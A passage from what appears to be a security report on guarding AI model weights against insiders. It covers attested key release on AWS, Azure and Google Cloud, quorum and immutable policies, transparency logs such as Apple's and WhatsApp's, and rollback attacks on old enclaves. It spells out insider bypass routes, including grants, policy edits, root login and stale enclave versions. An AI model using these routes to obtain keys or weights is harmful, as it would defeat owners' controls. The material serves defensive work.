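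A different approach may one day remove the need to trust the chip maker as well. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology run the compiler inside software that produces a mathematical proof of each calculation, according to Reproducible Builds. The result proves that a given compiler produced a given program from given source code. These proofs take a lot of computing, so proving the build of a whole enclave image with a Linux kernel is probably impractical for now.

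## Key policy administrators: AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves, Azure and Google Cloud

A company can still lose its weights if somebody changes which requests the KMS accepts, even if it built its enclave image honestly and confirmed the hash on a second machine. On AWS, the approved hash goes into a key policy, a document attached to the encryption key. Each key has exactly one key policy, but several groups of people can change who may decrypt with the key, some of them without editing the policy.

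### An AWS key policy in plain words

A key policy is a list of statements that each allow or forbid an action, sometimes under a condition. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes two conditions. One checks the image hash (used for hash pinning). The other checks a different measurement, such as the hash of the signing certificate (used for signer pinning) or of the Linux kernel. A request without a valid attestation fails both. According to AWS, an enclave in debug mode also fails both, because its measurements are all zeros.

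Suppose an owner creates a key in AWS's web console, accepts the default policy and adds AWS's sample statement for an enclave. Going by AWS's *Default key policy*, the result would include these permissions:

- The AWS account that owns the key may do anything with it, and the account's administrators may pass these permissions on.
- The key administrators may edit this policy, create further permissions called grants, and disable or delete the key. They may not decrypt with it.
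- The "data-processing" role, an identity that the host machine uses, may decrypt with the key if the request carries an attestation with the approved image hash.

Only the data-processing role's permission requires attestation. The console also prompts the owner to name "key users", who can decrypt without it. An owner who adds an engineer to that list, perhaps to test the key, allows that engineer to decrypt outside the enclave.

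AWS offers similar conditions for whole virtual machines that start from a measured disk image, so much of what follows applies to them too.

### Who can change the outcome

| Way to change who may decrypt | Who can use it | Why the attestation condition doesn't stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the key policy | Key administrators and account administrators | They can delete the condition or enter another hash |
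| Create a grant | Key administrators, and anyone else with permission to create grants | A grant cannot contain an attestation condition |
| Write an account-level policy | The account's identity administrators, under the default key policy | The new policy can allow decryption without attestation |
| Change the key's tags or aliases | Anyone who may manage these labels | Some permissions depend on the labels |
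| Log in as the root user, the account's original identity | Whoever holds its credentials | The default policy gives the account full control |
| Recover a locked key through AWS Support | Someone who convinces AWS that they represent the customer | Support can restore control of a key that nobody can manage |

AWS warns that key administrators can give themselves and others permissions that the policy doesn't list. The default policy also grants administrators some commands by their first word, such as "Create" or "Update". If AWS adds a new command that begins with one of these words, every key administrator can use it immediately.

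Grants are easier to overlook than policy edits because they leave the key policy unchanged, so a reviewer who reads only the policy won't see them. AWS compares the right to create grants to the right to set the policy. A person given this right by a policy can let someone else decrypt, including someone at another organization, without having permission to decrypt. The grant usually takes effect within minutes, and its creator can delete it after use.

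AWS's *Creating grants* lists two kinds of limit on a grant, neither of which checks which code is running. One requires the request to include particular labels describing the data, and the other ties the grant to a particular AWS resource.

The owner can close some of these routes. AWS's *Controlling access to grants* describes conditions that stop people from creating grants for certain operations, which could include decryption. AWS also documents a narrower version of the default statement, which keeps the root user in control but prevents the account's other administrators from giving access through their own policies. Both restrictions are part of the key policy, so anyone who can edit that policy can remove them.

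### Why one extra permission is enough

AWS allows a request if at least one permission covers it and nothing denies it. With A for each permission that might apply and D for each denial, the rule is:

allowed = (A₁ or A₂ or A₃ …) and not (D₁ or D₂ …)

The attestation condition on the enclave's permission restricts only that permission. A request from an engineer's laptop fails the condition, but if a separate grant lets the same engineer decrypt, KMS still allows the request. Adding more conditions to the enclave's permission would not block it.

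Prowler, an open-source security scanner, looks for this mistake. Its *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced* check requires an attestation condition on every permission for sensitive operations, and rates a missing one as high severity. Prowler recognizes an enclave key by a tag, by its name or description, or by a policy that already mentions attestation. If an insider removed all of these, Prowler might no longer check the key.

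An explicit denial is stronger, because it overrides every permission. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, from a small open-source project, includes a rule that denies decryption whenever a request has no attestation. With this rule, a grant to an engineer's laptop would be useless. But a rule that checks only whether an attestation is present would accept requests from any enclave, including an enclave running the engineer's own code. The denial should therefore cover every request whose hash differs from the approved one. Anyone who can edit the key policy can still delete the denial, so its main benefit is that the company has one route to guard closely instead of several.

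Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of that remaining route. An attacker takes over the administrator account of a model owner who uses AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which KMS key protects them, edits the policy to allow decryption, and decrypts the weights. A dishonest administrator would already have the access needed to do this. The attack does not involve the enclave, so reading the enclave's source code or repeating its build would not prevent it.

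In the example, a single account controls both the encrypted weights and the key. A company could keep them in separate accounts with different administrators. Someone who edited the key policy would still need another person's help, or a second break-in, to get the encrypted weights.

### Azure: the key itself leaves the vault

AWS KMS keeps its own key and returns only the decrypted data key. Azure's secure key release sends the stored key itself to the enclave, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. If the wrong program receives that key, every model encrypted under it is exposed, and withdrawing the program's permission afterwards doesn't help because the program already has a copy.

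According to Microsoft, Azure releases a key only if an access policy on the vault lets the machine request it and the machine's attestation satisfies a release policy attached to the key. An insider who controls only one of these policies can't obtain the key alone.

The sample release policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires a confidential virtual machine that uses AMD's SEV-SNP and complies with Azure's rules for such machines. The policy doesn't identify any code, so any program on a compliant machine would pass. The sample only illustrates the format, but an owner who copied it for model weights would rely on the vault's access policy to keep other programs out.

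A release policy also names the attestation service whose statements it accepts. The guide with the sample allows only Microsoft's service, but Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says that other services may work if their statements have the right format. If so, an insider who writes the policy could name a server that attests to anything. Reviewers should check the service's name as carefully as the hash.

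Release policies are editable by default, but Microsoft's *az keyvault key* describes an option to make one immutable. Microsoft's *Create Key* says that nobody can then change the policy "under any circumstances". This rules out an edit like the one in the white paper's example, as long as Microsoft's software enforces the restriction.

An immutable release policy controls only when the key may leave the vault. Azure can also use a key inside the vault to decrypt small pieces of data, which requires an ordinary permission rather than an attestation. An employee with that permission could have the vault decrypt the data key, then use that key to decrypt the weights. The owner has to withhold this permission from everyone, much as an AWS customer has to watch for extra grants.

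Staff who can create keys could also add a new version under the existing name. Weights already encrypted would stay under the old version's policy, but a provisioning program that always picks the latest version might encrypt the next model under the new one. Immutability also doesn't prevent deletion. Depending on the vault's settings, a privileged user may be able to delete a key permanently, which would cut off access to the weights without revealing them.

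### Google Cloud: the condition is somewhere else

In Google's Confidential Space, a workload author writes the program, an operator runs it, and data collaborators own the data or model. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, one person may hold several of these roles, but keeping them separate gives the best security.

The attestation condition is in a workload identity pool, which controls which outside programs may act as identities on Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, an attestation service checks the evidence from the machine and issues a token that describes the program. The pool compares the token with its conditions, and if they match, the program receives credentials to use the key or open the storage.

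The key's access rules name an identity from the pool but contain no image hash. A pool administrator can therefore accept a different image without changing those rules, and a key administrator who watches only the key would not notice.

Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* demonstrates this with two fictional companies, Primus, which owns an image-recognition model, and Secundus, which runs the model on its own machines. The pool's condition requires the hash of the approved container image, the production version of Confidential Space and the expected operator account. If Secundus substitutes another container image, the pool rejects it.

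This protects Primus from Secundus but not from an employee of Primus. Whoever follows the tutorial on Primus's side needs administrator roles over storage, program images, service accounts and identity pools. That person could read the model directly from storage, where the tutorial puts it without a separate encryption key. If a company did encrypt the model, the same person could still get it decrypted by changing the identity pool's condition or letting an ordinary user act as the approved service account. A tutorial has to be simple enough for one reader to complete, but a company that copied its permissions into production would give one employee all of this access.

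Outside testing hasn't covered this insider risk well. In an early review of Confidential Space, the security firm NCC Group excluded attacks that involved the workload's author. It did recommend giving customers guidance on managing identity pools and service accounts securely. Google's own threat model excludes tampering with the workload's third-party components, and Google expects data owners to audit the program before they approve it.

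### Three places for the KMS

Each of these services belongs to the cloud company that also runs the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this arrangement with two others. A dagger in the table marks an inference from their description.

| Where the KMS runs | Insiders at the developer | Insiders at the cloud company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cloud company's own service | Anyone who can edit the policy can open it | Could reach the service physically or over its network and bypass the policy | The developer has to trust the cloud company |
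| On a machine the developer controls | The machine's administrators can change its rules or software† | Cannot edit the policy, but control the network path from the enclave† | The developer must protect the keys and check attestations correctly |
| Inside an enclave | The people who write, build and approve the KMS's code can change its rules† | Have to defeat the enclave† | The key needs somewhere to survive a restart |

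The white paper says that a KMS on the developer's own machine "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". That is true if the attacker has taken over the developer's cloud account, as in the paper's example, but it is too strong for an insider, because someone at the developer administers that machine. A small team's homemade KMS could also have fewer safeguards than Amazon's, and a mistake in how it checks attestation signatures would let a fake enclave get the key.

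A developer can reduce its dependence on one cloud company without building its own KMS. Google Cloud describes how a program in Confidential Space can present its attestation to AWS, so the model could run on Google's machines while Amazon holds the key. An insider at either company would then control the machines or the key, but not both. The developer's own administrators might still control both accounts, unless the developer assigns them to different administrators.

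Microsoft has another mixed arrangement in public preview, in which the customer keeps a key on its own hardware and Azure forwards requests that need it (*External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*). Suppliers have begun to support this, including Entrust (*Taking Control of Cloud Encryption*, 2026). The customer's key never passes through Microsoft's systems, but the results of decryption do, because Azure returns them to the application. Microsoft's staff would no longer be able to decrypt stored data at will, but the employees who look after the customer's hardware would be able to block any decryption that needs the key.

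A KMS inside an enclave gives the most protection against both groups. The key originates there and never leaves, and if the release rule is part of the measured code, no administrator can edit the rule while the code runs. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the KMS may have to stay on continuously to keep the key in memory, and a power failure could destroy the key. The developer also needs a way to move the key when it updates the KMS. Whoever decides which new version may receive the key has much the same power as a policy administrator.

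### Splitting the power to edit

The simplest control is to separate a key's users from its administrators. AWS's console supports this with a list for each. A key administrator can't decrypt at first and has to grant someone permission to do so, which leaves a record. Separation does little harm in an emergency, provided more than one administrator can act. But a key administrator can remove the separation alone, so it protects mainly against mistakes and against thieves who steal a key user's password.

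Quorum approval prevents any individual from changing the key policy alone, because a change takes effect only after a set number of custodians approve it, for example three out of five. A company could enforce this with its ordinary change-approval software, but the administrators of that software could probably bypass it. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys, can enforce it more reliably. The HSM holds the custodians' public keys and rejects any change until it has enough valid signatures. The quorum must also control the list of custodians, or the person who maintains the list could appoint accomplices.

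Requiring several custodians to approve a change can delay it when the company needs it quickly. Suppose each of five custodians is unreachable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If any three can approve a change, the company will fail to reach enough of them about 0.9 percent of the time. If all five must approve, it will fail about 41 percent of the time. The failure rate could be higher in a real emergency, because a network failure or a public holiday may make several custodians unreachable at once.

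Custodians can also each hold a share of the key itself, using a method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. If recovering the key should take three custodians, the key is set as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point elsewhere on the parabola. Any three custodians can combine their points to determine the parabola and recover the key, but two learn nothing about it because their points are consistent with every possible key.

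If three custodians combine their shares of a key on a laptop, the laptop's owner gets the whole key. Google Cloud describes a safer design in which several owners hold shares and only an authorized program in an enclave can assemble them. An AI developer could give one share to an outside organization that sets its own conditions for releasing it. An insider who changed the developer's policy would still lack that share. However, the outside organization could delay every restart.

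### Policies that nobody can edit

Immutable policies offer the strongest protection against a policy administrator, but they also cause the most trouble when something goes wrong. If a company makes a policy immutable with only one image hash in it and later finds a serious flaw in that image, the policy will never accept the repaired image, because its hash is different.

To replace a flawed image, the company can create a new key and re-encrypt the weights' data key under it, which is quick because it doesn't have to re-encrypt the weights themselves. But if the company has blocked all other access to the data key, only the old image can obtain it. The company must therefore have either built that image to hand the data key to a successor or kept another copy of the data key or the weights. Whoever chooses the successor regains the power that immutability was supposed to remove, and someone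 could steal a spare copy. The flawed image can also keep using the old key until the company disables or deletes that key.

An immutable policy could use signer pinning so that updates would not need a new key. The signer would then have permanent power over the weights, and the company could not remove a stolen signing key from the policy.

AWS treats a key policy that nobody can edit as a mistake. When someone creates a key, AWS checks that they will be able to change its policy later, and the default policy includes the root user partly to keep the key manageable. Azure customers can make a policy immutable, but they should probably do so only for a small, stable program with a tested way of moving to the next version.

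### An offline KMS and alerts

For especially risky models, the white paper suggests keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the model. This protects the weights even if someone has prepared a harmful policy edit. If staff connect the KMS manually, a server that fails at night stays down until someone is available. An automatic system is faster, but the people who control it can bring the KMS online themselves.

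The method suits a model that a few approved users run occasionally. A popular service starts and replaces servers all day, so its KMS would rarely be offline. On AWS, an owner could get a similar effect by disabling the key between uses, but a single key administrator can re-enable it. Under Azure's preview, a customer with its own hardware can physically disconnect it, and an insider would then need access to the room as well as a password.

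Alerts don't block anything, so they interfere least with emergency work. AWS records the attested measurements in CloudTrail, its activity log, for each key request from an enclave. If a key protects only weights, any successful decryption without an approved measurement should trigger an alert, which would rarely be false. Under hash pinning, an alert on every policy edit would go off with each new release, and staff could get used to approving these alerts without checking them.

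To stop a theft, an alert has to arrive before the insider finishes copying. Copying a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, so a security team on duty might have time to stop it. If the insider copied the encrypted file months earlier, they only need to copy the data key, which takes a fraction of a second. KMS alerts are therefore much more useful if the company also guards the encrypted file and monitors who copies it.

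An account administrator may be able to turn off the logging or redirect the alerts, so the company should send the records to a separate account whose administrators can't edit key policies. Publishing policy changes in a log that outsiders can inspect would make the changes even harder to hide.

### Emergency access

Each of these controls makes it more likely that a company will lock itself out. The company may already have destroyed the unencrypted weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for the most dangerous models, so losing the key would mean losing a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A careful company will therefore keep an emergency way to regain access, which also needs protection from insiders.

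On AWS, one employee who has the root user's password and second login device could usually get past every limit on the key administrators. AWS discourages using the root user except in emergencies, but nobody can delete it without deleting the account. The company could give the password to one person and the device to another, and set an alert for any root login. If neither the key administrators nor the root user can access the key, the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access, so the security of the weights also depends on how AWS checks the identity of whoever asks.

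Azure's Managed HSM keeps each customer's keys in a separate partition of an HSM and produces a recovery package when the customer first sets it up. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains that this package is the only place outside the service's enclave where the customer's credentials and keys exist in readable form, and that it is encrypted to a key the customer provides. Anyone who obtained both the package and that key could presumably recover the contents without satisfying any release policy. The company should store the package and the key in different places, under different people, and split the key among several custodians.

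Emergency staff rarely need the weights. They need to get a working enclave running again, which usually means adding a hash to a policy or bringing a KMS back online. A company can therefore give them a quick way to restore the last approved image and its policy, and require the full quorum for anything new. This doesn't work if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in that image, because restoring it would be dangerous. The custodians would then have to approve a repair that few people have had time to read.

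## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and public logs of enclave releases

A company can require several custodians to approve each new enclave image and policy edit, but the custodians are its own staff, and outsiders would not know if they approved something harmful. Users of Apple's and Meta's AI servers are in a similar position, because they send private data to the servers and cannot see how it is used. Both companies enter each software release in a transparency log, an append-only record in which others can detect later changes. Users' phones refuse to send data to a server that runs unlogged software.

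### How a log proves what it contains

Most transparency logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, so that people can check the log without downloading all of it. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. That hash, the root, depends on every entry, so altering any entry changes it. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

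Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, which documents a log of operating-system images for its phones, describes two proofs. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, and the operator wants to prove that it contains C. The operator supplies the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The checker hashes C and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If the final hash equals the signed root, C is in the log.

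Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Downloading the hash of every entry would take about 34 megabytes.

For a consistency proof, suppose the log held only A to D when the checker last looked. The checker has kept the old root, the combined hash of those four entries. The operator now supplies the combined hash of E to H, and the checker combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new signed root, A to D have not changed. An operator who had secretly replaced B could not supply a hash that produced the new root. Some other log sizes need a few more hashes.

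Neither proof shows that an entry is harmless. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide from a project that develops log software, distinguishes checking the log's operator from reading the entries. It warns that people often complete some of the checks and assume they have done them all. Sachde points out that web browsers, which rely on logs of the certificates that identify websites, skip the check that each certificate is in a log. They accept signed promises from two logs instead, so users still have to trust the logs' operators.

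### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, show a victim the one that contains a malicious release, and show everyone else the other. Each tree would pass both proofs. Apple forbids this in its rules for certificate logs, but someone still has to detect violations.

A witness is an independent organization that stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is correct. Devices reject any root without enough witness signatures. An honest witness never signs two conflicting trees, so the operator needs dishonest witnesses for devices to keep accepting both.

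The number of dishonest witnesses the operator needs to get both trees signed depends on how many signatures devices require. If there are n witnesses and devices require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, all of whom would have to sign both trees. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough if devices require three signatures, but the operator would need at least three if devices require four. Requiring four signatures would also mean that the log stops working whenever two witnesses are offline.

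Witnesses see only hashes, so they can do this job without learning what the entries contain. The attestable builds design by Hugenroth and colleagues from Cambridge and Linz depends on enough of the log's operators or witnesses being honest.

### Apple's log

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody except the user can see the data in a request. Apple runs a public log and enters the measurements of every software image that its production servers use. A request then works like this:

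1. The server's hardware signs an attestation of the software it is running.
2. The phone checks the attestation and confirms that the log contains the same measurements.
3. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.

An Apple engineer who secretly installed altered software on a server would receive no readable requests. To receive them, the engineer would have to get the software approved and permanently recorded in the public log.

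Apple also promised to publish the software, including the operating system and all relevant programs, within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. Until then, researchers may have only a hash of the software. Once Apple publishes it, they can compare it with the log. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple has released a security guide, a virtual research lab and the source code of some components. Apple pays between $50,000 and $1 million for serious flaws. Most of the source code remains closed, so researchers mainly have to study compiled programs.

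Apple also uses the log when it adds servers. Each new server needs a certificate from an authority that Apple keeps offline. According to Apple's system description of June 2026, the software that prepares these certificates first compares the server's measurements with the log, and the process needs a quorum of several people. A KMS could check the log in the same way before releasing a key.

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only ledger, which lists all the Google hardware in the service. If a component could leak users' data when compromised, its attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chips alone should not let anyone fake the attestation. Apple still decides which software its devices trust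 and says it will publish all the programs. It planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features on users' phones. Google trains the models, designs the AI chips they run on and operates the data centers, so independent checks matter even more than in Apple's arrangement with Google, where several companies would notice different kinds of tampering.

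### WhatsApp's outside ledger

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses AI to summarize messages and suggest replies, and runs in enclaves at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta. Meta submits the hash of each enclave release to the internet company Cloudflare, which records it in a log and returns a signature with the time and a serial number. The WhatsApp app contains Cloudflare's public key and rejects any server that can't show a valid signature. The signature proves only that Cloudflare recorded the hash, and Cloudflare does not vouch for the code.

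Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, lists five kinds of log entry: programs, lists of withdrawn releases, AI models, the models' standing instructions, and the identities of approved host machines. Meta keeps the models and their instructions private but logs their hashes, which shows that a company can commit publicly to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

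In early 2025, six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 working weeks examining the system. Their threat model included Meta engineers who commit malicious code, deploy a malicious image or leak a model's weights. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an insider run something other than what the public log appeared to show:

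| Weakness | Possible result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the image | An insider could make it run extra code without changing the attestation | Meta now checks these settings |
| The app did not check which log an entry came from | It would accept software that was only in an unmonitored test log | Meta fixed the most serious part |
| A failed check of logged files did not stop the main service | The server could start with unlogged files | Fixed |
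| Hashes of private files left out the file names | An engineer could swap the files' roles without changing the hash | Not fixed; Meta relies on other controls |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the images from source | Reading the source would not reveal what the images contained | Partly fixed |

According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational. The firm thinks Meta could have caught many of the problems by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. A company that adds a log check to its own KMS should likewise test that it refuses unlogged images. NCC Group audited the same service separately and listed 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

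Hess and colleagues also criticized the log's structure, because Cloudflare signs each entry separately and nothing links an entry to earlier ones. If Cloudflare gave two researchers different hashes for the same entry, they could discover it only by comparing their copies entry by entry. The auditors suggested including a hash of the previous state in each new entry, so that two people with the same latest entry would also have the same history. Meta replied that an attack would require two companies to work together, and promised cryptographic verification in future versions. In October 2026 the white paper still described the log as a simple one, not a Merkle tree.

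A simple log at another company is already useful to a company worried about its own staff. For example, a Meta employee can't delete an entry from a log kept by Cloudflare without help from someone there. A tree with several witnesses would also protect against a dishonest Cloudflare employee.

### Why this only partly carries over to weights

Apple's and WhatsApp's logs protect users, whose phones check the log before sending anything. The companies also write the software that makes the check, so users still have to trust them to some extent, but millions of people receive that software and researchers can examine it. A developer that protects its own weights has no outside users whose devices check the log. It owns the weights, employs the people who might steal them, and runs the KMS that would have to check the log.

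| | Apple and WhatsApp | A developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses unlogged software | Users' phones | The KMS, if the developer builds in the check |
| Who reads the releases | Outside researchers and hired auditors | Someone the developer appoints |
| What a bad release exposes | Requests it handles before someone stops it | The whole model, permanently |

The KMS should release the data key only if the attestation matches a log entry and comes with a valid inclusion proof. This is stricter than hash pinning, because a policy administrator who approved a secret image would also have to log it. Amazon's conditions for enclaves compare measurements but don't check proofs from a log. A developer that runs its own KMS inside an enclave could put the check in the measured code. A developer on Amazon's cloud could allow only a small, separate program to edit key policies, and have that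 program check the log first. An account administrator might still bypass that program, so running a KMS inside an enclave is safer if the developer can build it well.

The developer must also assign someone to read the log, because few outsiders will volunteer to check a public log of hashes if they can't obtain the images. The reviewer could be a security team that reports to a different executive, an auditing firm, or the cloud company. The reviewer needs the image, the source code and the build's attestation as well as the hash, but shouldn't be able to approve releases or edit policies, since that would create another insider with power over the weights.

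Frequent releases make reviewing them much harder. Meta releases a new base image for its WhatsApp enclaves every week with the latest Linux fixes, so a reader would have to check about 52 images a year, in addition to the applications. This is another reason to prefer a small loader that rarely changes.

Apple's 90-day limit would also be far too slow for protecting model weights. If Apple released software that leaked requests and a researcher discovered the leak a month later, Apple could withdraw the software and protect all later requests. But a developer whose release leaked weights would have lost its model on the first day, so someone has to read each release before it can obtain the key.

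### Logging changes to key policies

An insider who can edit a key release policy may not need a new image at all, so the developer should log policy changes too. An entry could contain:

| Content | Form in the public log |
|---|---|
| Position in the log, time, and when the change takes effect | Readable |
| The key and the model it protects | Salted hash |
| The old and new policies in full | Salted hashes |
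| Measurements added or removed, with the attestation of each build | Salted hashes |
| Who proposed and approved the change, and why | Salted hash |

An ordinary hash would not hide all of this, because an outsider could hash every employee's name and look for a match in the log. A salted hash includes a long random number, so only people who know the number can test a guess. The developer would give the numbers and the full records to its appointed reader, who could check them against the public entries.

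*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. A signed record links hashes of the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An auditor can then confirm that the agency used the model it declared, and applicants never see the weights. Bicakci stresses that this does not prove the evaluation was fair. Similarly, a correct policy entry would show who approved a change and when, but not whether the approvers were honest.

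A cloud company, an auditor or even a rival AI developer could act as a witness, because witnesses need only the roots and consistency proofs. Cloudflare already does related work for WhatsApp by verifying proofs about the app's log of users' encryption keys. However, witnesses would learn how often the developer changes its policies, and an attacker might infer from a sudden run of changes that the developer was repairing a flaw. The developer could hide the pattern of changes by publishing one root at the same time every day, but urgent changes would then have to wait.

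The log must cover every way of changing who can decrypt, not only edits to the policy. On Amazon's cloud, it needs entries for grants, account-level permissions, emergency logins and changes to the logging system. A separate program should also read the live settings every few minutes and compare them with the log, because an administrator who finds an unlogged route will not report it.

### Whether a log can stop a theft

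If the KMS logs a change after making it, the log can reveal a theft but not prevent it. An insider who already had a copy of the encrypted weights could obtain the data key before anyone read the entry. Requiring the entry before the change helps very little if the change takes effect immediately afterwards, because nobody has time to read the entry.

A log can prevent theft if the KMS also delays each policy change. For example, a new policy could take effect 72 hours after its log entry appears, and the log's reader could block it during that time. An insider who wanted to allow decryption on a laptop would have to log the change three days ahead. The KMS should also require the reader's signature, because a change made just before a long holiday might otherwise take effect unread. Requiring a signature would let the reader delay legitimate releases, so the company would need a deputy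 who could sign instead.

The wait also delays urgent repairs. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the running image, waiting three more days could do more harm than approving the fix in a hurry. The company could allow a shorter wait when more custodians agree, but an insider might invent an emergency to get it. It could also shut down the affected service until the reader had finished, which costs money but keeps the weights safe. A developer could reasonably accept a shutdown for its most dangerous models but not for a popular product.

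Even with a waiting period, the log can't stop a leak that the reader fails to recognize, because an approved image with a hidden flaw would still have a correct log entry, a valid proof and a genuine attestation.

A log that reveals a theft but doesn't prevent it is still useful, because the thief can't erase the evidence. On an ordinary system, an administrator might change a policy, take the key, restore the old policy and delete the records. With a public log, once witnesses have signed a root that covers the change, deleting its entry would make the next consistency proof fail. The company would learn which key the thief obtained, when, and whose approval allowed it, and could warn other organizations that the model had been stolen. This should deter an employee who hopes to keep their job, but probably not one who has already arranged to leave the country.

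## Old enclave versions: the Windows enclave attack and Intel's and AMD's version numbers

A company can review an enclave image, build it twice and log its hash, and still find a serious flaw in it six months later. Even after the company releases a repaired image, the old image's hash and signature stay valid because the file hasn't changed, and the KMS keeps giving the old image the key until someone withdraws its permission. In a rollback attack, an attacker runs a flawed but previously approved version to obtain a key it should no longer get.

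Rollback attacks give host administrators more power than they have in the earlier table of roles, where they need somebody else to plant a flaw in the enclave. An old version already has a flaw, and a public security bulletin may describe it. An administrator needs only a copy of the old image, which was once on the company's servers, and a policy that still accepts it. Reviewers have no malicious code to find, and the attestation is genuine.

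Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and warn that such attacks could be devastating. They advise owners who retire an enclave to remove its access to the key, and to take extra care if they retired it because of a flaw.

### Akamai's work on Windows enclaves

The white paper cites research by the security company Akamai, which also presented it at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2025. The research concerns a Windows feature that isolates part of a program's memory, called an enclave, from the rest of the program and even from the ordinary Windows kernel. Windows loads code into an enclave only if it is signed with a special certificate from Microsoft. But any program may load any signed module, so in effect Windows uses signer pinning with no minimum version.

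Akamai looked for a signed module with a known flaw and found one that Microsoft's Edge browser uses. The module did not check the memory addresses it received from its host program. A member of Google's Chrome security team had discovered the flaw, which dates from 2023. Microsoft has since warned developers that an enclave can't trust anything from its host program.

This flaw let Akamai read and write any data in the enclave's memory, and Akamai used the enclave to hide malware from security tools. It couldn't run its own unsigned code inside, because Windows blocks code created while an enclave is running. Akamai thinks an attacker might get around that block by stringing together pieces of code already in the enclave, but it did not demonstrate this. It described attacks on these enclaves as still largely theoretical.

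Akamai did not try to steal a key or a model. The white paper's hypothetical attacker runs arbitrary code in the old enclave, which is more than Akamai managed. However, a thief may not need to run code there, since reading the enclave's memory would be enough to steal the weights. The research is good evidence that old signatures remain usable if nobody withdraws them, but it reveals little about how easily an attacker could break into an old inference enclave on a GPU server, which would have different software and different flaws.

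Akamai advises companies to list their legitimate uses of enclaves and investigate any others. A KMS is a good place to do this. Nobody has a good reason to request the key with an enclave version the company has retired, so such a request should trigger an alert even if the KMS refuses it.

### Who sets the version numbers

A security version number (SVN) is a counter that goes up when a security flaw is fixed, but not when features are added. A verifier, such as a KMS, can set a minimum SVN and refuse any code with a lower one, without listing every old hash.

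Intel and AMD number their own firmware, and some enclaves also have a number for the customer's code:

| Technology | Number set by the chip maker | Number set by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Covers the processor's microcode and related components | The enclave's signer sets it in the signed file |
| Intel TDX | Covers the microcode and the module that isolates virtual machines | None in the original design, so the customer has to put a version in the measured configuration |
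| AMD SEV-SNP | Covers the boot loader, security firmware and microcode | Optional; set in a signed block that accompanies the virtual machine |

The attestation includes these numbers, so the KMS can compare them with its minimums. It needs separate minimums for the firmware and the enclave image, because a flaw in either can leak the weights even if the other is perfect.

In SGX, version numbers also affect sealing, in which an enclave encrypts data with a key that the processor derives for it, so that it can store the data on the host's disk. An enclave can obtain sealing keys for its own version number and lower ones, but not higher ones. An enclave updated from version 5 to version 6 can therefore still read its old data, but version 5 can't read what version 6 stored.

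Version 4 can still read any data it stored. If it saved the weights' data key on disk to make restarts faster, a host administrator could start version 4 again and recover the key without contacting the KMS, so editing the key release policy would not help. The enclave should therefore fetch the key from the KMS at every start. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) proposes another remedy for small devices, an on-device trusted monitor that records the latest version of each enclave and blocks older ones from starting. The monitor also blocks newer versions that haven't gone through the proper update procedure.

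### AMD's chain of hashes

AMD builds the version number into the key that signs attestations. Each chip contains a root secret, r. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and firmware with number v receives a seed made by hashing r repeatedly:

seed(v) = r hashed 255 − v times

The chip hashes the secret 249 times to get the seed for version 6, 250 times for version 5 and 251 times for version 4. Anyone with version 6's seed can hash it once more to get version 5's, but someone with version 5's seed can't get version 6's, because a hash function can't practically be reversed. The chip repeats this procedure for the boot loader, the security firmware and the microcode, and derives the signing key from the result. AMD supplies a certificate for each chip and combination of versions, so old firmware can't produce a signature that matches a newer version's certificate.

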